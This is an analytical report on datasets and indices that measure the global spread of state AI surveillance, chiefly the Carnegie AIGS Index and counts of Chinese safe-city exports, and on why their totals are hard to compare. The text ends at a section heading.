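# Measuring the global spread of state AI surveillance: datasets, indices and their reliability

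## What state AI surveillance is and what it means to measure its spread

State AI surveillance is when government bodies identify, track or assess people using software that learns from data. Police forces, city councils, interior ministries and intelligence services use it, in democracies as well as dictatorships. It differs from older methods because the software learns from examples instead of relying on rules written by people. Face recognition software, for instance, learns to tell faces apart by processing many images of them. It can then check every passer-by for a wanted person, which no police force could afford to do with human watchers.

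Several research groups have tried to count the countries that use AI surveillance. The best-known count is the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, compiled by Feldstein (2022), lists 97 of 179 countries. The meaning of such a number depends on which technologies the researcher includes and how far a project must have progressed before it counts.

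### Four technologies

Facial recognition matches a face in a photograph or video against a database of known faces. *ALL YOUR FACES ARE BELONG TO US* (McMillan, 2026) describes the live version that police in Cambridge, England, have begun to use. A camera captures each passing face, and software converts its measurements into a biometric template, in effect a string of numbers. The software compares this template with those of people on a watchlist and raises an alert if two are close enough. An officer then looks at the images before deciding whether to approach the person. In two six-hour operations in nearby Peterborough, police scanned 56,534 faces against watchlists of just under 580 people each. The software raised ten alerts, and police confirmed nine. Police can also run facial recognition on stored footage or photographs after the event.

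A safe city platform is a city-wide network of cameras and sensors linked to a police or security command centre. Feldstein (2019), in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, quotes Huawei's description of the platform the Chinese company built in Nairobi: 1,800 high-definition cameras, 200 traffic surveillance systems and a command centre supporting 195 police stations. Learning software added to such a network may read number plates or match faces, or it may flag unusual movements and gathering crowds, as in the showcase system that Huawei gave the French town of Valenciennes. Platforms range from having all these functions to having hardly any. A system in which officers watch the camera feeds without such software may be marketed as a safe city, but it is not AI surveillance under the definition above.

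Smart policing is data analysis used to direct police, find suspects or predict crime. Some programs predict where crime will happen. PredPol, which more than 60 American police departments were using in 2019, used two to five years of a city's crime records, updated daily, to mark small boxes on a map where it predicted the next offences. Because police find more crime where they patrol more, these predictions can send them back to districts they already over-police.

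Another branch assesses individuals. In Xinjiang, in western China, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines camera footage, checkpoint scans, and health and bank records, and flags people whom the security forces then detain for questioning. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) cites investigations which found that simple fixed rules, with no machine learning, determined the detentions. The platform still qualifies as AI surveillance because the cameras feeding it relied on advanced computer vision.

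Automated social media monitoring uses software to read posts in bulk. A classifier sorts posts by subject or supposed threat, sentiment analysis scores how hostile a text is, and network analysis maps who is in contact with whom. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) reports that Iranian agencies have used sentiment methods to estimate public attitudes, and that general-purpose language models now offer all of these functions to anyone. *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026) describes documents in which the US immigration agency ICE sought real-time monitoring of social media and daily summaries of "negative references to ICE". The tools can be quite ordinary. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes an ICE contract with Hootsuite, a company better known for helping businesses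 manage their social media accounts.

### Disputed borders

Ordinary cameras meet the definition only if software analyses their pictures. Whether to include spyware and internet filtering is more contentious. Spyware breaks into one person's phone and filtering blocks content, and neither needs software that learns, so Feldstein classified spyware as communications surveillance and filtering as censorship, both separate from AI surveillance. The case for including them is that the same security agencies often buy all of these tools and use them together. Feldstein does not apply this separation consistently, since *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* includes Pakistan's $18.5 million system for monitoring internet traffic among its examples.

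The index's categories also changed between editions. In 2019 Feldstein excluded social media monitoring and spyware. By 2022 he had added social media monitoring as a fourth category, and he found it in 38 countries. Some of the difference between the two totals may therefore reflect the added category rather than spread.

Private systems that police can use are the hardest to classify. The 2022 index leaves out surveillance in privately owned spaces such as malls and hospitals. *Facial recognition and mall cameras in Hong Kong's SmartView programme* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's police said in November 2026 that they could connect cameras in the first shopping malls to their own network, SmartView, by the end of the year. In the United States, neighbourhood associations and businesses buy number-plate cameras from the company Flock Safety and own the data, which police then search. Sania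 and colleagues report that these cameras are in more than 6,000 cities. A mall camera counts as state surveillance from the day police run recognition on its feed if the definition is based on use by a government body, but not if it is based on ownership.

### From offer to abuse

A surveillance project passes through stages, and most of the disagreement between datasets arises because their compilers count projects at different stages. A system is *offered* when a vendor or politician proposes it, and *bought* when a government body signs a contract. It is *installed* when the equipment and software are in place, and *working* when they perform as the contract specifies. It is *used* when officials run it on real people, and *abused* when that use violates human rights law, which requires a clear legal basis, necessity, proportionality, and an aim wider than the government's own interest.

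In 2020, a vendor demonstrates a safe city platform in Sorvana, an invented port city, and the mayor tells the press that the city will be run by AI. In 2021, the council signs a contract for 1,000 cameras, 600 of them with facial recognition. By the end of 2022, the contractor has mounted 700. The command centre opens in 2023, but the recognition software cannot connect to the national identity register, so officers watch the screens themselves. Technicians fix the connection in 2025, and police load a watchlist of 400 wanted people and run it on 90 cameras. In 2026, someone at the interior ministry adds the organisers of a dock strike to the watchlist.

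A dataset of purchases lists Sorvana from 2021, with 1,000 cameras, while a dataset of systems in use lists it only from 2025, with 90 cameras. Both are accurate. In 2024, a researcher who had the contract would say that Sorvana has AI surveillance, while one who had visited the command centre would say that it does not.

Projects stall at each of these points. A Thai minister boasted of a smart city in Phuket and of wristbands for tracking tourists, but a Thai technology expert told Feldstein that the city had only free Wi-Fi. In September 2025, the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham announced £3.2 million for surveillance technology, with plans for live facial recognition at ten busy sites. Eleven months later, the cameras were not yet operational, according to Liberty Investigates' *Councils are using facial recognition technology in CCTV cameras* (2026).

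Two councils in the same investigation show the difference between having a working facial recognition system and using it. Preston has switched on facial recognition in 130 cameras and North Tyneside in 193. North Tyneside runs watchlists on all of its cameras and adds people at the request of the police. Preston has a watchlist on a single indoor camera, for people banned from the town hall, and the software on the other 129 has no list of wanted faces to search. Counting enabled cameras would therefore make the two councils look similar, although North Tyneside has 193 cameras with a watchlist and Preston has one.

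Projects can also skip a stage or reach one indirectly. Valenciennes received its system as a gift, which a search for purchases could easily miss. The Moscow metro introduced facial recognition for paying fares, and Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 the authorities had used it to identify and detain 141 residents over protests.

### Presence, scale, use and effect

Presence means that a country has at least one documented system, whatever its size or purpose. Feldstein deliberately recorded only presence because he thought so little was known that grading countries by degree would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. As a result, a country with a trial in one town is recorded the same way as a country that films every junction.

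Scale is how much surveillance a government has deployed, measured in cameras, cities or people covered. Figures can disagree even for a rich and heavily reported city like Hong Kong. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, gives SmartView more than 5,000 cameras. The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026) gives more than 10,000, citing the government's annual Policy Address. The lower figure may be out of date. Both report that the network will grow to 60,000 cameras by 2028.

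Use is what officials do with the equipment, such as running searches, scanning faces and stopping people. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the facial recognition cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and that police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people.

A system's effect is the difference it makes, and arrests do not measure that, because police would have caught some of those 173 people anyway. Hong Kong's police credit the SmartView cameras with nearly 2,200 solved cases and more than 2,800 arrests, but those figures predate the use of facial recognition across the network, so they do not measure what it adds. The evidence that surveillance fails to reduce crime is no stronger. Feldstein notes that after the government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, total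 crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years, but nobody knows what would have happened without the cameras. He quotes the political scientist Sheena Greitens, who called rigorous evidence on the effect of Chinese platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". Political effects are even harder to measure, since they may not require a working system. People in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment to Feldstein as "security theater" meant to intimidate, which it could do even if it were hardly used.

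### How a count goes wrong

A measure is valid if it captures what it is named after, and reliable if repeating it gives the same result. It can be either without being the other. Two research assistants counting press releases about "smart cities" will probably reach the same total, which makes the count reliable. But it is not a valid measure of AI surveillance, because it includes projects such as Phuket's whether or not they involve AI surveillance.

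A dataset's detection rate is the share of countries with an AI surveillance system that it records as having one. A false positive is a country or a single deal wrongly recorded as involving AI surveillance. False positives can occur even when researchers are careful. For example, three English councils told the website Comparitech that they used facial recognition, then told Liberty Investigates that they did not.

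The invented figures below describe 100 countries, half with an open press and half with a closed one. AI surveillance systems are equally common in both halves.

| Press | Countries | Really have a system | Correctly recorded | False positives | Total recorded | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 | 30 | 27 | 1 | 28 | 90% |
| Closed | 50 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 18 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 42 | 4 | 46 | 70% |

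The published total would be 46 when the true total is 60. That error is tolerable if everyone reads 46 as a minimum, and a statistician with good estimates of both error rates could work back towards 60. The comparison between the two rows is more misleading, because countries with an open press appear 50% more likely to have a system when the whole difference comes from the reporting. A compiler who demanded stronger proof would remove some of the four false positives but would also lose real systems, probably mostly in the closed countries.

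Any error rate should also be reported with its denominator. The one alert in Peterborough that police did not confirm was 10 percent of all alerts but about 0.002 percent of the faces scanned.

### Why the subject is hard to observe

Secrecy is the obvious reason. Eduardo Ferreyra of the Argentine rights group Asociación por los Derechos Civiles points out in Feldstein's essay that governments avoid publishing contracts for surveillance technology. The public often learns of a system only after it is running. Democracies are not reliably more open about the technical details. Sania and colleagues studied six systems in six countries, and for five of them, including the American and British ones, they found little or no complete information about the models and training data.

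Vendor publicity, by contrast, can inflate estimates of spread, because companies have an incentive to overstate their reach. Huawei listed 40 countries for its smart-city technology in 2017 and reportedly 90 a year later. Other firms avoid being associated with surveillance and keep their documents private. Researchers who rely on company material will therefore overrepresent the firms that promote their surveillance work.

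The third difficulty, which may be the one that gets worse with time, is that counting cameras does not show which functions are switched on. Buyers of the AI cameras now going up in British towns choose which functions to use, and some councils have so far left facial recognition off. Hong Kong began installing its SmartView cameras in 2024 and activated facial recognition across the network on 16 November 2026. A street count would have found the same cameras the day before and the day after. Purchasing records are of limited help. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) argues that they can be late and selective, and that they capture formal adoption better than daily use.

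Researchers work around these difficulties with five kinds of evidence. Some search press reports and public documents, country by country, to index which governments have which technology. Others record individual exports and sales, largely from company and lender announcements. A third group sends country specialists a fixed questionnaire and combines the answers into a score. Technical researchers look for physical or digital traces, such as devices that respond to a network scan or cameras visible in street photographs. Some investigators obtain procurement files and leaked documents, or visit the city to observe for themselves.

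## The Carnegie index: counting countries from press reports and public documents

Searching public documents country by country requires the fewest resources of these methods. One researcher with a few volunteers can cover nearly the whole world, as Feldstein did for the 2019 edition of the AIGS Index. His table has a row for each country where he found AI surveillance and a tick for each technology he found there. The reliability of the total depends on what evidence he required for a tick.

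### How Feldstein filled in the table

He took his list of countries from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an academic project that rates political systems and leaves out states with fewer than 250,000 people. He dropped the Palestinian territories and Zanzibar because other sources treat them inconsistently, which left 176 entries. Not all of them are sovereign states; Hong Kong, for example, has its own row.

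One full-time researcher and the volunteers worked through the list in English and other languages, collecting news articles, company documents, academic papers, reports by campaign groups and submissions from experts. Most of this material dated from 2017 to 2019, with the oldest from 2012 by Feldstein's account. He put all of it in an open online library, where anyone can look up the evidence for a country. Outsiders later used the library to find some of his mistakes.

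He sorted the sources into three tiers. The first was major newspapers and magazines, such as the *New York Times* and the *Economist*, and the second was major national media. The third was web articles, blog posts and other weakly supported material, which he used only when several sources agreed.

These tiers rank outlets by reputation, which is a fair guide to whether a reporter made something up but a poor guide to whether a camera system works. A first-tier newspaper can accurately report a minister's unfounded claim about the system. Corroboration has a similar weakness, because three websites may all have copied the same press release. It is also unclear which tier company documents belong in, since a vendor's case study is neither journalism nor a blog post, and the vendor has the most to gain from exaggerating.

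For each country, Feldstein asked whether AI surveillance was documented and, if so, which of three types: safe city platforms, facial recognition or smart policing. He left out what he called enabling technologies, such as cloud computing and automated passport gates, reasoning that they support surveillance but do not directly carry it out. Excluding passport gates is debatable, because they match travellers' faces and check their identities against watchlists.

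The method has no rule about how far a project must have progressed to count. If a national newspaper had reported the signing of the contract in Sorvana, the invented port city, that report would have been a second-tier source, and the index would probably have marked Sorvana's country as using facial recognition four years before police in the city ran a watchlist.

Feldstein declined to grade countries because he feared adding his own bias, so Denmark and the United States look alike, with ticks for all three technologies. The yes-or-no coding also makes large countries more likely to get ticks, because one documented system is enough and a country with hundreds of police forces has many more places where one might be found.

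### The 2019 results

At least 75 of the 176 countries, or 43 percent, had AI surveillance. Facial recognition was the most common type, found in 64 countries, followed by safe city platforms in 56 and smart policing in 52 (the paper gives 53 in one place). Feldstein wrote "at least" throughout, and the totals make sense only as minimums.

Forty of the fifty countries with the largest military budgets were on the list, compared with 35 of the other 126. Feldstein argues that governments that invest heavily in security also want the latest surveillance tools. But the yes-or-no coding could also produce some of this pattern, because countries with large military budgets tend to be large themselves, with more agencies that might buy a system and more journalists to write about it.

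Technology from Chinese companies was present in 63 countries and technology from American companies in 32, so at least 20 countries had both. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had safe city projects from Huawei and facial recognition cameras from the Japanese company NEC. Huawei was far ahead of every other supplier:

| Supplier | Home country | Countries in the 2019 index |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 50 (including China) |
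| Hikvision | China | 15 |
| NEC | Japan | 14 |
| IBM | United States | 11 |
| Palantir | United States | 9 |
| Cisco | United States | 6 |

The index counts a company as present in a country if it has at least one documented project there, so these figures measure how widely suppliers have spread, not how much they have sold.

Feldstein found circumstantial or anecdotal evidence of AI surveillance in at least eight other countries, including Angola, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary, Peru, Sri Lanka, Tunisia and Turkmenistan, but left them out because he could not verify enough of it. Adding these eight would have raised the total to 83, or 47 percent. Leaving them out was consistent with his rules, but the published table has no "unclear" category, so a reader who sees only the table cannot tell Turkmenistan from a country where he found nothing. In a state as closed as Turkmenistan, a lack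 of public documents is weak evidence that the government does not use AI surveillance.

### IPVM's critique and Feldstein's replies

*Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, from the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, is a detailed outside check of the 2019 edition. IPVM's writers know from a model number what a camera can do. They went through the online library, sent Feldstein their objections and published his answers.

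Their most damaging finding was that some of the sources described ordinary cameras. Three were case studies of equipment from the Swedish manufacturer Axis, two from 2009 (China and South Korea) and one from 2013 (Argentina). All three involved simple network cameras without AI, although in Argentina another company had supplied number-plate reading. The two from 2009 also predate the 2012 starting point Feldstein gave for his sources.

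The row for the United States had similar problems. It listed Infinova because of a case study of conventional cameras on the Los Angeles metro, and Pelco because of an article about a press release and a market report that only mentioned the company. Feldstein thanked IPVM, said he had removed such material from the index, and promised that future public versions would include the changes. He added that he had done his best to separate AI from other technology and had discarded many sources as a result.

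These mistakes hardly affect the total of 75. Argentina, for example, would still be counted because its row also lists Dahua, Huawei, NEC and ZTE. The risk is greater for countries with little evidence, where one misread case study could be the only reason for inclusion. IPVM's examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, because its writers selected bad cases rather than a random sample. The Infinova case does show that one vendor document could be enough to put a company in the table, whatever corroboration was required elsewhere.

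IPVM also questioned whether some sources concerned government surveillance at all. The library's entries for Canada included a project in Markham to detect water leaks and flooding, a news story about shopping malls testing facial recognition, and a Microsoft document about Canada's AI industry. Feldstein answered that the Markham project had never counted towards the index, because he had tagged it "smart city" and an item counted only if it also had the tag "safe city". He renamed the tag "smart city (non-surveillance)" to make this clear. He conceded the point about the malls, which a private developer ran, and deleted the story. IPVM printed no reply about the Microsoft document.

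IPVM made the opposite objection, that the index missed most of the AI cameras on the market. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country. An American web shop stocked the same facial recognition camera that the company supplied in Xinjiang, and in the previous year Hikvision had taken an AI roadshow to 71 cities in 20 European countries. Feldstein replied that he was documenting large-scale use by governments. He wrote that we learn little from a few standalone cameras in a police department, whereas 1,000 facial recognition cameras in a capital, connected to an operations centre, are "a much different story". He added that his subject included policing software as well as video.

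The first half of this reply is convincing, because a camera listed in a web shop is only for sale, and most of its buyers are not governments. But the "at scale" test is not in the published method, which requires only documented presence. If Feldstein did exclude small deployments, then some countries left blank in the index have a few AI cameras, and nobody else could repeat his count without knowing his threshold.

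The "key companies" column had the worst errors. China's row omitted Megvii, a facial recognition company that did 95 percent of its business there, and included Axis, whose presence in China was negligible. The US row omitted BriefCam, which IPVM described as by far the most common AI service among US police departments. SenseTime, then the world's most highly valued AI start-up, appeared only under Mongolia. IPVM itself wrongly wrote that Panasonic appears nowhere in the index, when the published table lists it under Thailand.

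IPVM concluded that the ranking of suppliers reflected publicity. Huawei and IBM ranked high because they had documented their city projects, even though IBM had cancelled its video analytics programme in spring 2019. The index counted Hikvision in only 15 countries, one more than NEC, although Hikvision sells almost everywhere. Feldstein later cited an estimate that Hikvision and Dahua make nearly 40 percent of the world's surveillance cameras. That share includes cameras without AI, but it is still hard to reconcile with the index's count for Hikvision.

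The 2019 paper had already listed uneven company publicity as a limitation. In answer to IPVM, Feldstein said he did not want to drop company names altogether but wanted to be accurate about who supplied what. The 2022 edition labels the column more modestly as "frequently mentioned companies", which fairly describes what a search of public documents can find.

Publicity may also have influenced the list of countries, which IPVM did not examine. Huawei is the only company listed for 18 of the 75 countries, and it is listed for 11 of the 12 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Other evidence may well support the ticks for those countries, but if Huawei had been as discreet as some of its competitors, the 2019 total could have been noticeably lower with the same cameras in place.

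### From 18 countries to 47

A year before the 2019 paper, the American democracy organisation Freedom House had found Chinese AI surveillance technology in 18 of the 65 countries it studies. Feldstein wrote in the paper that the number had "risen to forty-seven" of the same 65. If this reflects real growth, the share rose from 28 to 72 percent in about a year.

The 47 appears to be a mistake. Feldstein's table includes 47 of Freedom House's 65 countries, but that is the number with AI surveillance from any supplier. The rows for Canada, Colombia, Georgia, Lebanon and South Korea contain no Chinese company. Removing those five leaves 42, and one of these is China, which Freedom House did not include among its 18, so the comparable number is 41. Counting the whole table in the same way gives 63 countries with Chinese technology, which matches the paper's worldwide total, so the mistake seems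 to affect only this comparison.

Even the counts of 18 and 41 measure different things, since Freedom House's is closer to a count of recent events and Feldstein's is a running total. The 18 come from a table in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018*, separate from the country scores for which the report is better known. The table covers events from January 2017 until publication in the autumn of 2018, so it would leave out a system that a city bought in 2015 and kept running. Feldstein's sources went back further, and he counted whatever they showed.

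Feldstein, for example, dates Marseille's partnership with the Chinese company ZTE on a city-wide surveillance project to 2016, but Freedom House lists France only for Chinese telecoms equipment. France is therefore one of the countries that seem to have adopted AI surveillance between the two counts, although its project began before either.

The definitions differ as well. Freedom House counted intelligent monitoring systems and facial recognition from Chinese companies, while Feldstein's wider categories also included safe city platforms and smart policing. *The Rise of Digital Authoritarianism* (Shahbaz, 2018), the main essay in the Freedom House report, describes companies that were combining AI and facial recognition to build systems for spotting threats to "public order". Its leading example is an agreement the company CloudWalk had signed with Zimbabwe for a national facial recognition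 database, which was not yet a working system.

Sixteen countries are on both lists, 25 are only on Feldstein's, and two, Azerbaijan and Sri Lanka, are only on Freedom House's. Feldstein left those two out, along with six others, for lack of verifiable evidence. An extra year of sales alone doesn't explain the difference between the lists, because it should not have removed any country. The two research teams looked at Azerbaijan and Sri Lanka at nearly the same time and disagreed about whether the evidence was good enough.

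Some of the 25 may be new adopters. Uganda's $126 million purchase of a facial recognition system from Huawei, for example, made the news in August 2019, a month before the index came out. But 25 is the most growth the two lists could show, and some of the difference must come from older projects, wider categories and a different search. To measure one year's growth, a researcher would have to apply the same definition to both years and date each system by its contract or first use.

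### The 2022 update

Feldstein called the second edition the *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index* and last updated it in March 2022. The same problem of comparison arises here within a single dataset.

| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries examined | 176 | 179 |
| Countries with AI surveillance | 75 (43%) | 97 (54%) |
| Safe city platforms | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
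| Social media surveillance | no such category | 38 |
| Period of most sources | 2017–2019 | 2017–2022 |

Both editions draw on the same online library and on open sources. The newer one has a clearer scope, and its exclusion of private spaces would have ruled out the Canadian mall story that IPVM found. It is less clear about the difference between acquiring capabilities and using them, since its description applies both "acquired" and, a few lines later, "actively using" to the same 97 countries.

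In his 2022 essay *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, Feldstein writes that the 2019 index already measured four types of system, including social media monitoring, but the 2019 paper has only three. Anyone who relied on the essay would wrongly think that the two totals covered the same technologies.

Social media surveillance, the new category, can be the only reason for listing at most 19 of the 97 countries in 2022, because the other 78 had facial recognition, which counted in both editions. Under the 2019 categories, the 2022 total would be between 78 and 97 countries, or 44 to 54 percent, and the low end of that range would be almost no increase from 2019.

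The term "big data" may also have widened the index. Smart policing grew the most, by 17 countries, and is the category where ordinary data analysis is hardest to separate from software that learns. Whether a police force that maps its crime records in a spreadsheet belongs in the index depends on how strictly the compiler interprets the term.

### Spread or more searching?

Even if the categories had stayed the same and every entry were correct, the rise from 75 to 97 would have at least two possible explanations. The same 107 countries could have had AI surveillance in both years, with the detection rate rising from 70 to 91 percent as more documents came out and the library grew. Or the detection rate could have stayed at 70 percent while the true number of countries rose from 107 to about 139. The published totals are therefore consistent both with no spread and with spread to about 32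 new countries.

The design of the index also pushes the total upwards. The 2022 edition still counts evidence from as early as 2012, and neither edition describes a rule for removing a country that has switched its system off. A country can also be added because later evidence confirms an old suspicion. Eight countries narrowly missed the list in 2019. If documents about them had since appeared, they would make up more than a third of the 22-country increase, even if their governments had bought nothing new.

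Some of the increase is probably real. Feldstein describes falling prices, state subsidies for Chinese exporters and a pandemic that brought surveillance vendors new business. But the index can't be used to measure how fast the technology spread, because it does not date the systems. In 2019 Feldstein thought it nearly impossible to determine in which year a particular system was in use. Looking up when each of the added countries signed its first contract would provide a partial check. Countries with contracts from before September 2019 would be late discoveries, and the rest might reflect real growth. Until someone does this, 54 percent is best read as the share of countries for which one small team had found public evidence by March 2022.

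### The index since 2022

There seems to be no later edition. In February 2026, the data archive that hosts the index still listed the June 2022 version as current. Carnegie's interactive map, *AI Global Surveillance Technology*, still showed the 2019 edition with its 176 countries. The index therefore has two official totals, 75 and 97, and readers who start from the map will find the lower one.

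Other work still relies on the 2022 data. Feldstein used them to report AI surveillance in 44 of 67 "swing states", his term for weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. Economists who record surveillance sales have re-read the index's bibliography for their own work. The data are now more than four years out of date. The figure of 38 countries for social media surveillance is probably the most outdated, because general-purpose language models have made that kind of monitoring available to any agency with an internet connection.

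The closest thing to a newer survey is the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), for which a network of country experts assessed 135 countries. Most of it covers what governments and civil society groups are doing to make AI responsible, but it also documents cases in which governments used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, including mass surveillance, social scoring and AI-powered tools in armed conflict. Feldstein would count a police force that runs facial recognition under a clear law, but it might not appear among these cases at all. A military targeting system could appear among them but falls outside his index. Comparing the two surveys to show a trend would therefore be the same mistake as comparing the 18 and the 47.

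## Counts of Chinese surveillance exports and technology transfers

The AIGS Index includes suppliers from every country, but most other counts from the same years include only Chinese suppliers, and several cover only Huawei. The usual reason given is that China is "arguably the leading exporter" of comprehensive AI surveillance systems, as Brookings (2022), a Washington research institute, described it. Chinese projects are also easier to search for, because Huawei and its rivals sell them as packages called "safe city". American politicians were also asking about China in particular, and in May 2019 the US House intelligence committee held a hearing on "China's Digital Authoritarianism".

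Even a perfect record of Chinese exports would miss China itself and the 12 of 75 countries in the 2019 edition of the AIGS Index that had no Chinese supplier. Chin and Lin (2022), in *China's Quest to Launch a New Era of Social Control*, trace the commercial surveillance market to the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when companies from the United States, Israel, Germany, France and Canada began selling tracking tools, mostly spyware. Russian exporters also sell surveillance technology to some of the same countries as Chinese exporters. The political scientist Sheena Greitens testified to a US congressional commission that researchers still lacked a systematic comparison of the two (*China, Regime Security, & Authoritarian Collaboration*, 2025).

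These omissions matter most for conclusions about China. If 60 percent of the countries that buy Chinese platforms are autocracies, a researcher would still need the same figure for the customers of American, Israeli or Japanese companies to tell whether Chinese companies sell to autocracies more than others do. A dataset of Chinese sales doesn't include that figure.

### Greitens's count of platforms

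*Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020) identifies at least 80 countries that adopted Chinese surveillance platforms between 2008 and 2019, most of them in the last few years of that period. Greitens's team searched company, government and media reports in English, French, Spanish and Chinese, so they could have missed contracts reported only in the Russian, Arabic or Portuguese press.

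A project counted as an adoption only if it included a platform that combined and analysed data from sources such as cameras, number-plate readers and criminal records, and that supported at least one command centre. A city that had only bought Hikvision cameras did not qualify. However, the definition does not require machine learning, and Chin and Lin call the early safe city systems "rudimentary", so some of the 80 countries may have had a command centre without AI.

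The report maps the countries without listing the projects, so a reader cannot tell how far each project had got. This matters for Greitens's main example, a system of 12,000 cameras that the Philippines agreed on with Huawei and a Chinese construction company in November 2018. The system was to cost close to $400 million, almost all of it covered by a loan from a Chinese state bank. Construction was due to start only in early 2020, and the system was not supposed to be fully working until 2022.

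Greitens applied stricter equipment criteria than Feldstein but still counted more countries. Feldstein's 2019 Carnegie index lists safe city platforms in 56 countries, from suppliers of all nationalities. A few months later, Greitens counted Chinese platforms alone in at least 80. She did not require AI, which may explain some of the difference, but the rest probably comes from a more thorough search, which would mean that the Carnegie index missed many platforms.

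It can also be hard to say who supplied a system. Greitens notes that one company often provides the core platform while others add layers to it, and that some cities mix Chinese and Western technology. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei's Smart Cities creep* reports that Myanmar's government installed 335 Huawei cameras in the capital, Naypyidaw, along with software that checks faces and number plates against a wanted list. Huawei says it did not supply the recognition software, so the project would be included in a count of Huawei's camera sales but not in a count of its AI sales.

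Greitens found that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt the platforms, which suggests that local demand contributes to their spread. Countries of strategic importance to China were also more likely to adopt them, which suggests that Beijing promotes them too. The level of democracy made little difference. France and Germany had such projects, as did Laos and Saudi Arabia. In a later working paper with Edward Goldring, which Greitens described in her testimony, the strongest predictor of adoption was whether a country had a strategic partnership with China, and at what level.

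Some of that last correlation may come from publicity. The Philippine deal was one of 29 agreements that the two governments signed during a state visit by Xi Jinping, and researchers can find such a deal far more easily than a mayor's routine purchase. Greitens writes that mayors, provincial governors and local heads of public safety often make the initial decision. If their purchases go unreported more often, the data will overstate how much countries close to Beijing buy relative to other countries.

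In November 2025, *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) still cited the total of over eighty countries, which it dated to before the pandemic.

### Huawei's 700 cities

According to Huawei's *2018 Annual Report*, the company's safe city products "serve" more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. The report names seven countries: Brazil, Mexico, Serbia, Singapore, Spain, South Africa and Turkey. When Greitens asked for the full list in 2019, Huawei declined to provide it. Its Chinese rival ZTE claimed 160 cities in 45 countries.

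Greitens thought the true number probably lay between Huawei's figure and researchers' lower ones, since the company gains from exaggeration and researchers cannot find everything. But Huawei and the researchers probably weren't counting the same thing, so splitting the difference makes less sense. Huawei does not define "serve" or say whether Chinese cities are among the 700. Its report mentions private broadband networks for safe cities in Thailand and Egypt, which help government departments work together and need not involve cameras.

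Even a city that has cameras may have very few. In 2015, Huawei gave Kampala, Uganda, a starter system of 20 cameras at ten locations, worth about $750,000. Chin and Lin describe it as partly an advertisement. A list of cities served would have counted Kampala the same as Lahore, which had 8,000 cameras.

The annual report lists Huawei smart city projects in only about 160 cities and 40 countries, far fewer than the company's safe city totals, even though Greitens describes safe city platforms as one component of its smart city projects. Huawei must therefore count the two by different rules. This may also explain its apparent jump from 40 countries in 2017 to 90 a year later. The first number could refer to smart cities and the second to safe cities, in which case the difference between them would not measure growth.

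Independent evidence suggests that Huawei exaggerates, although this evidence concerns crime rather than numbers of cities. The company claimed that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its safe city systems covered. *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* (2019), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington research institute, compares this claim with Kenyan police statistics. They show that crime fell by less than that in Nairobi and rose slightly in Mombasa, the two cities with the equipment.

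But part of the gap must be real systems that outsiders never found. Huawei's contract for a safe city project in Mauritius, for example, required the police and the national telecoms company to invoke confidentiality when campaign groups asked about it. The figure of 700 cities is probably a fair count of customers for a product line. It can't be used to estimate the number of cities with AI surveillance, because some of the customers may have bought only a radio network. Nor is it an upper limit on that number, because it covers only one supplier.

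### The two think-tank counts

CSIS also counted safe city agreements between Huawei and buyers abroad, and identified 73 in 52 countries from English and Chinese sources published up to September 2019. Its criteria were much looser than Greitens's. It included any agreement that used the safe city label or covered any one of Huawei's listed security products, even ordinary CCTV cameras. It counted memorandums of understanding as well as contracts, and some of the buyers were private companies. Its total is still lower than hers because it covered only one supplier and searched in only two languages.

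In April 2019, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published *Mapping China's Tech Giants*, which maps the overseas activities of Chinese technology companies. According to Greitens, it covers 43 countries.

| Count | Suppliers | Data up to | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPI | Chinese technology companies | April 2019 | Surveillance technology | 43 countries |
| CSIS | Huawei | September 2019 | Safe city agreements, including memorandums | 73 agreements in 52 countries |
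| Greitens | All Chinese companies | 2019 | Platforms with a command centre | At least 80 countries |
| Huawei | Huawei | 2018 | Cities "served" | Over 700 cities in more than 100 countries and regions |

These totals are not independent of each other. CSIS used both the AIGS Index and ASPI's research as sources, along with Huawei's promotional videos. If Feldstein misread a case study for the AIGS Index, the mistake could reappear in the CSIS count and look like confirmation.

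CSIS found that 71 percent of the agreements were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free". It did not give the percentage of all countries with those ratings, so the figure does not establish that Huawei sells disproportionately to such governments. Middle-income countries also accounted for 71 percent of the agreements, and CSIS concluded that income seemed to predict adoption as accurately as freedom did.

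CSIS does not appear to have updated its safe city count. In April 2021 it published a second Huawei dataset, which contains 70 agreements in 41 countries, according to Axios' *Huawei's cloud services find government buyers* (2021). Those agreements are for cloud computing and online government services, so treating the second dataset as an update of the first would suggest an unsupported slight decline in safe cities. It is unclear whether ASPI still maintains its map, and the figure of 43 countries is more than seven years old.

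### Carter and Carter on the effects of Huawei's projects

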